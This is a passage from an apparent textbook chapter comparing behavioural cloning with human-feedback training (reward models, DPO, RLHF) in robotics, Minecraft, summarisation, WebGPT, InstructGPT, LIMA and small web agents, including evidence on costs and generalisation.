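These robots had an advantage over BASALT agents, because anyone can check whether a plug is in its socket. Laundry is closer to a hard-to-specify task. Raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, but the researchers combined those into a single success-or-failure result, with a time limit.

Amin and colleagues used a reward based on the idea that when success is a yes-or-no question, finishing sooner is always better. On MakeWaterfall, this reward would push the agent towards the quickest waterfall that judges would accept. An agent that spent another minute looking for a beautiful valley would get less reward, even though its picture was better.

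Comparisons between attempts avoid this, because a judge can prefer the slower attempt. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, adapted direct preference optimisation to diffusion policies that had first trained by cloning. DPO needs to know how likely the policy is to take each action, which a diffusion policy doesn't provide directly. But each step of removing noise has a known probability, so the method adds up the changes over all K steps:

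g(a) = b · Σₖ log [π(aᵏ⁻¹ | aᵏ, s) / clone(aᵏ⁻¹ | aᵏ, s)],

where s is the situation, aᴷ is pure noise and a⁰ is the finished action. As in ordinary DPO, training raises g for the preferred behaviour relative to the other.

Vatsa and colleagues also wanted the method to tolerate bad labels. They use each comparison to rule out the policies that disagree with it, but conservatively, so that a wrong comparison is less likely to rule out a good policy. They report strong performance on long manipulation tasks even with 30% of the labels corrupted, well above the 5% to 10% error rate of the human judges in the Atari experiments.

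The method assumes that when a person prefers one whole episode to another, every step of the preferred episode is better than the matching step of the other. This would be a problem in Minecraft. In BuildVillageHouse, the player who built the better house may have taken a long detour to reach the site, and training would encourage the detour too.

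## Clones against feedback-trained language models

Researchers have compared clones with feedback-trained policies on a much larger scale in language than in Minecraft. A pretrained language model can already write fluent text, so judges usually choose between two reasonable attempts.

### Writing as a series of actions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action and the reward function is missing.

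For a demonstrator's answer a₁, …, a_T to a question q, supervised fine-tuning maximises

log π(answer | q) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

which is behavioural cloning with tokens in place of key presses.

The missing reward is hard to supply because people can't fully state what makes a piece of writing good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labellers to judge summaries of Reddit posts for essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The earlier criteria generally counted for more, but labellers had no fixed rules for trading one against another. For a post by a writer anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, four labellers chose a summary that slightly misstated her doubts, and three chose one that was accurate but missed the general point.

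ROUGE, a common formula for scoring summaries, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary written by a person. Its scores agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from clones, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on pairs from a feedback-trained model. On the latter pairs, the probability that a clone gave to each summary predicted labellers' choices no better, while a reward model agreed with them 62% of the time.

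### Three comparisons at OpenAI

Stiennon and colleagues cloned Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, then trained the clone on labellers' comparisons. Two later OpenAI projects used the same approach. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web through a text-based browser. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT to carry out written requests of all kinds. In all three projects, reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving away from the clone, and hired labellers judged the results.

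| | Reddit summaries | WebGPT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About 117,000 | About 6,000 | About 13,000 |
| Judgments collected | About 65,000 comparisons | About 21,500 comparisons | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for each of 33,000 prompts |
| Opponent in the evaluation | The Reddit users' own summaries | The clone | The clone |
| How often judges preferred the model | 61% for a feedback-trained model, 43% for a clone ten times its size | 58% with reinforcement learning, 68% with best-of-64 sampling | 73% |

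The summary figures aren't head-to-head results, but the Bradley-Terry formula can roughly convert them into a head-to-head preference rate. If the formula holds, judges would prefer the small feedback-trained model to the much larger clone about 67% of the time, so the three projects found fairly similar gains.

In a better-known result from Ouyang and colleagues, judges preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on demonstrations, so that gap combines the effects of cloning and feedback. The 73% figure instead measures what feedback added to the clone.

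With feedback, two of the systems also outperformed their demonstrators. Judges preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues note that a clone might also be preferred more than 50% of the time by being less erratic than the people it copied, as happened with the chess clones.

Best-of-64 sampling improved WebGPT more than reinforcement learning did, and combining the two added little. Sampling lets the model try many more websites before an answer is chosen. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from clones and best-of-N sampling, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

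### What else could explain the gains?

The Reddit users never saw the labellers' criteria, so part of the gain on summaries may come from teaching the model what the labellers wanted. Better demonstrations might also have taught it this.

On a standard dataset of news articles, labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average score of 6.23 out of 7, and the human reference summary 5.54. Adjusting for length narrowed the gap but didn't reverse it. A perfect clone of these references would therefore score lower than a program that copied the first three sentences. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it added information that wasn't in the article.

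This objection is weaker for the other two projects, where hired labellers wrote demonstrations under instructions similar to those for judging outputs. The InstructGPT labellers could have favoured outputs that matched their own habits, but a separate group who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

Feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of their advantage over clones of the same size (6.7 billion parameters). After an adjustment for length, judges still preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to those written by Reddit users about 65% of the time.

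The comparison also depends on how much effort goes into tuning the clone. Nakano and colleagues found that adjusting the clone's training time and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they first saw between cloning and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues trained their clone for 16 passes over the data because the longer training improved human ratings, even though held-out loss started getting worse after one pass. They used the reward model's score to choose which version to keep.

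So even the clones in these comparisons benefited from human judgments. A developer with only demonstrations would have had trouble finding such good versions.

None of the three projects tested whether the judges' time would have been better spent writing more demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues say a fair comparison would have required this but considered it prohibitively expensive.

### A thousand good examples

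The choice of demonstrations can matter more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. Judges preferred the clone trained on 13,000 purpose-written demonstrations to either model at least 70% of the time. The public collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

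*LIMA* (2023), as described in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs. Judges tended to prefer the result to Alpaca 65B, which had trained on 52 times as much data. They rated LIMA at least as good as Google's Bard 58% of the time, but Claude and GPT-4 generally did better than LIMA.

The comparison with Alpaca is good evidence that carefully selecting demonstrations can matter more than having many of them when a pretrained model already has most of the skills it needs. The comparisons with Bard, Claude and GPT-4 are less informative about feedback, because those systems differed from LIMA in much more than final-stage training. Testing what feedback adds would have required training LIMA on preference comparisons too.

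A small dataset can also leave gaps in a model's safety. In an analysis of 50 of LIMA's answers, half were excellent and only six failed to follow the prompt. But LIMA responded safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit.

Even a handful of demonstrations can help a model write like one particular person. DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), treats the person's demonstrations as better than the model's own attempts. Each demonstration then provides many comparisons that no one has to judge, and the method works better than plain fine-tuning on the same examples.

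DITTO's normalised win rate rose from 0% with one demonstration to 5% with two and 11.9% with three. Four more demonstrations raised it only to 15.4%. A few examples apparently reveal much of an author's style, but the method has no information about which parts of that style the author would like to improve.

### Why would a reward model help?

Comparisons clearly contain information that demonstrations don't. Training a reward model on them and then using it to train the policy usually works better than training the policy on them directly with DPO, but the reason is less obvious. The reward model learns only from those comparisons, and the policy's practice adds no new human judgments, so the extra step can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any.

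Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training through a reward model should lead to the same policy as direct training under ideal conditions, where both networks can represent the same preferences and training finds the best fit. This is because the algebra behind DPO implies that a reward model and its best policy predict exactly the same choices between answers.

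They tested this on Reddit summaries and trained both policies with DPO, so that the training algorithm couldn't explain a difference. The first policy learned directly from the human comparisons. For the second, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and trained on the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o, acting as judge, consistently preferred the second policy's summaries. The same procedure also improved a policy that had already been trained on the human comparisons.

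Swamy and colleagues then examined several explanations. More samples didn't seem to be the reason, because nearly tripling the practice data barely helped. A better penalty for moving away from the starting point couldn't explain the gap either, because both policies had the same kind of penalty. The usual argument that practice teaches recovery from mistakes also fits poorly, since an ordinary language model can't delete what it has written.

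Their preferred explanation is that judging is simpler than writing. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reached the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. A reward model may learn the simple rule from fewer comparisons, and trial and error then produces a policy that follows it. Direct training has to search through all policies, including ones that no simple rule would favour.

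Some of the evidence fits this well. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Reward models that scored whole summaries were also more accurate than those that had to build up the score token by token, as a policy does.

But Swamy and colleagues claim only that this explanation held up better than the others in their tests. The experiments covered one task, with a language model as the judge. They also tested two ways of using comparisons against each other, so they don't measure how much comparisons improve on demonstrations alone.

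### Tasks with an answer key

A related debate is about whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning works better on tasks where a program can check the answer. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a visual navigation task. When the rules or images changed after training, models trained by reinforcement learning adapted better, while fine-tuned models seemed to have memorised the training rules. However, the reinforcement learning models had also been fine-tuned first, and they needed this stage to keep their output in a stable format.

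Later work has questioned how much of the gap comes from the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap in models that handle both images and text by filtering their fine-tuning data. It also cites earlier work in which small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning on some reasoning tasks.

These results are weak evidence about hard-to-specify tasks, and success at card games doesn't show that human feedback generalises better than cloning. A program that checks sums provides new, correct information about every attempt, even those unlike the demonstrations. A reward model for summaries can only extrapolate from the human judgments it learned from, and it may be wrong about unfamiliar attempts.

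Stiennon and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They tested models trained on Reddit posts on news articles, with no further training.

| Model (6.7 billion parameters) | Average quality out of 7 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
| The same approach plus human feedback | 5.25 | 175 |
| Clone of news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |

The model trained with feedback on Reddit posts scored nearly as well as a clone trained on news summaries. Longer summaries tended to score higher, so length may explain some of the feedback-trained model's lead over the Reddit clone, but not why it nearly matched the news clone, which wrote much longer summaries. The news clone wasn't a very strong baseline, since the demonstrations it learned from were often poor.

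Both methods can also make a model lose some of the abilities it had. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than the original GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these losses without making judges like the model less. The comparison was with the original GPT-3, so it doesn't show whether cloning or feedback causes greater losses.

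### Learning from good answers alone

For many vague tasks, expert answers exist but nobody has compared different attempts. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from these expert answers, then trains the policy to maximise it. One approach trains a network, often called a critic, to score expert answers above the model's own. The model is then trained to write answers that the critic scores highly.

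This gives the model a score for its own complete answers, which plain fine-tuning doesn't do. But the critic may learn to recognise experts by their favourite phrases or the typical length of their answers, just as the automatic preferences in BASALT could reward smooth camera movement.

Contrasting expert answers with the model's own isn't enough to improve on cloning. Swamy and colleagues show this for a simple version of SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as preferable to an answer the model has just written. Each update raises the log-probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the model's answer. Averaged over all the answers the model might write, the effect of the second part is zero:

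Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ is the direction in which training would adjust the network. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total can't change. What remains is exactly the fine-tuning update. Practical methods usually give more weight to some pairs than to others, so this result doesn't rule out gains from them. But any gain has to come from something other than the contrast itself.

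*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another way to learn from expert answers without a judge. The model first writes out its reasoning z, and its reward depends on how likely it then is to produce the expert's answer a*. One choice of reward is

log π(a* | q, z).

The probability itself could serve as the reward instead, but this barely works for long answers. Suppose an expert's answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50%. The probability of the whole answer is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If better reasoning raises each token to 60%, the probability is still only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so the model gets almost no reward for a large improvement. The logarithm rises from −69 to −51, a change large enough for the model to learn from.

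On a vague task, this reward still has one of cloning's main limitations, because it measures closeness to the expert's answer instead of quality. An expert's summary is only one of many good ones, so reasoning that leads to an equally good summary with different wording may get a low reward.

### Web agents that copy a stronger model

Compounding error is easier to see in agents that use a web browser, because one wrong click can take the agent to a page its demonstrator never visited. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, trained small models to copy successful runs by GPT-5.5. Because the demonstrations came from a model and the tasks had a pass-or-fail score, the results apply only indirectly to recordings of people doing tasks that are hard to specify.

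At each step, the agent writes its reasoning, a plan and some notes before giving the browser a command. It sees only the latest page, so its earlier writing serves as its memory. The training method, WebKD, works much like DAgger. The small model attempts a task, and the teacher finds the first mistake in each failed attempt and rewrites every step from there on. DAgger normally corrects only the action, but the WebKD teacher also corrects the reasoning and notes that led to it.

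The table gives success rates on TimeWarp, a benchmark of simulated websites. GPT-5.5 itself scored 70.9%.

| Training method | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the commands only | 9.7% | 12.3% | 19.4% |
| Cloning everything the teacher wrote | 29.8% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on success or failure | 30.4% | 26.5% | 20.7% |
| Teacher takes over after the mistake | 25.6% | 25.0% | 34.3% |
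| WebKD | 41.1% | 34.6% | 39.8% |

Cloning the full text helped a great deal, probably because it taught the agents to keep useful notes. Corrections in situations the agents had reached themselves helped further. When the teacher takes over instead, its actions determine which pages come next, so the later examples may show situations the small model would never reach.

The corrections needed some care, because most of the loss came from the teacher's unfamiliar wording. The commands made up only a few percent, a similar imbalance to the rare moment of pouring water in MakeWaterfall. Ishmam and Marino therefore had the teacher write in the small model's style, which raised success for the smaller Qwen model from 33.0% to 41.1%. They also gave each sentence s of reasoning a weight based on

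log P(correct command | all the reasoning) − log P(correct command | the reasoning without s).

In training, a sentence that makes the right command much more likely gets more weight than one that only changes the style.

TimeWarp also complicates the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better. On five website designs that the models hadn't seen in training, the Gemma clone succeeded 28% to 32% of the time, compared with 15% to 18% for reinforcement learning. The two methods were about equal for the smaller Qwen model. These designs changed how the websites looked, and adjusting to that may be easier than learning new rules.

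WebKD's largest gains came from checking steps and answers and from getting out of loops, as one would expect if corrections teach recovery. But every method succeeded less than 8% of the time on a benchmark of live websites, so none of these small agents was close to reliable.

### What demonstrations and comparisons cost

Whether judging takes less work than demonstrating depends on the task, though people often assume judging is easier. In WebGPT, a demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. Judges had to read two answers and check whether the references supported their claims. In total, the demonstrations took about 1,550 hours and the comparisons about 3,600.

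In BASALT, comparisons were more expensive. At the players' rate of $20 an hour, the playing time in an average demonstration cost about 55 cents, or $2.17 for a house. A comparison in the 2022 evaluation cost almost $5. (The cost of demonstrations would be somewhat higher with setup and training included.)

Ranking several answers at once takes less labelling effort per comparison. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. But these pairs overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

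Training on human feedback takes computation as well as labelling. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on their comparisons, and reinforcement learning for their larger model took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days.

None of the three OpenAI projects compared feedback training with spending the same amount of human time on more demonstrations, but WebGPT's figures allow a rough estimate of the result. Its reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons, which took people roughly 2,700 hours to make. In that time, they could have written about 10,700 more demonstrations, making the dataset 2.7 times as large. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the clone's score by about 0.13, on a scale where a lead of 1 point means that judges prefer an answer 73% of the time. If that trend had continued, the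 larger dataset would have raised the score by about 0.19, and judges would have preferred the new clone to the old one about 55% of the time.

With the comparisons, reinforcement learning reached 58% and best-of-64 sampling reached 68%. The comparisons therefore look like the better use of people's time, but reinforcement learning's advantage is small enough that a modest error in the estimated trend could remove it. Best-of-64 sampling has a clearer lead but requires generating 64 answers to every question.
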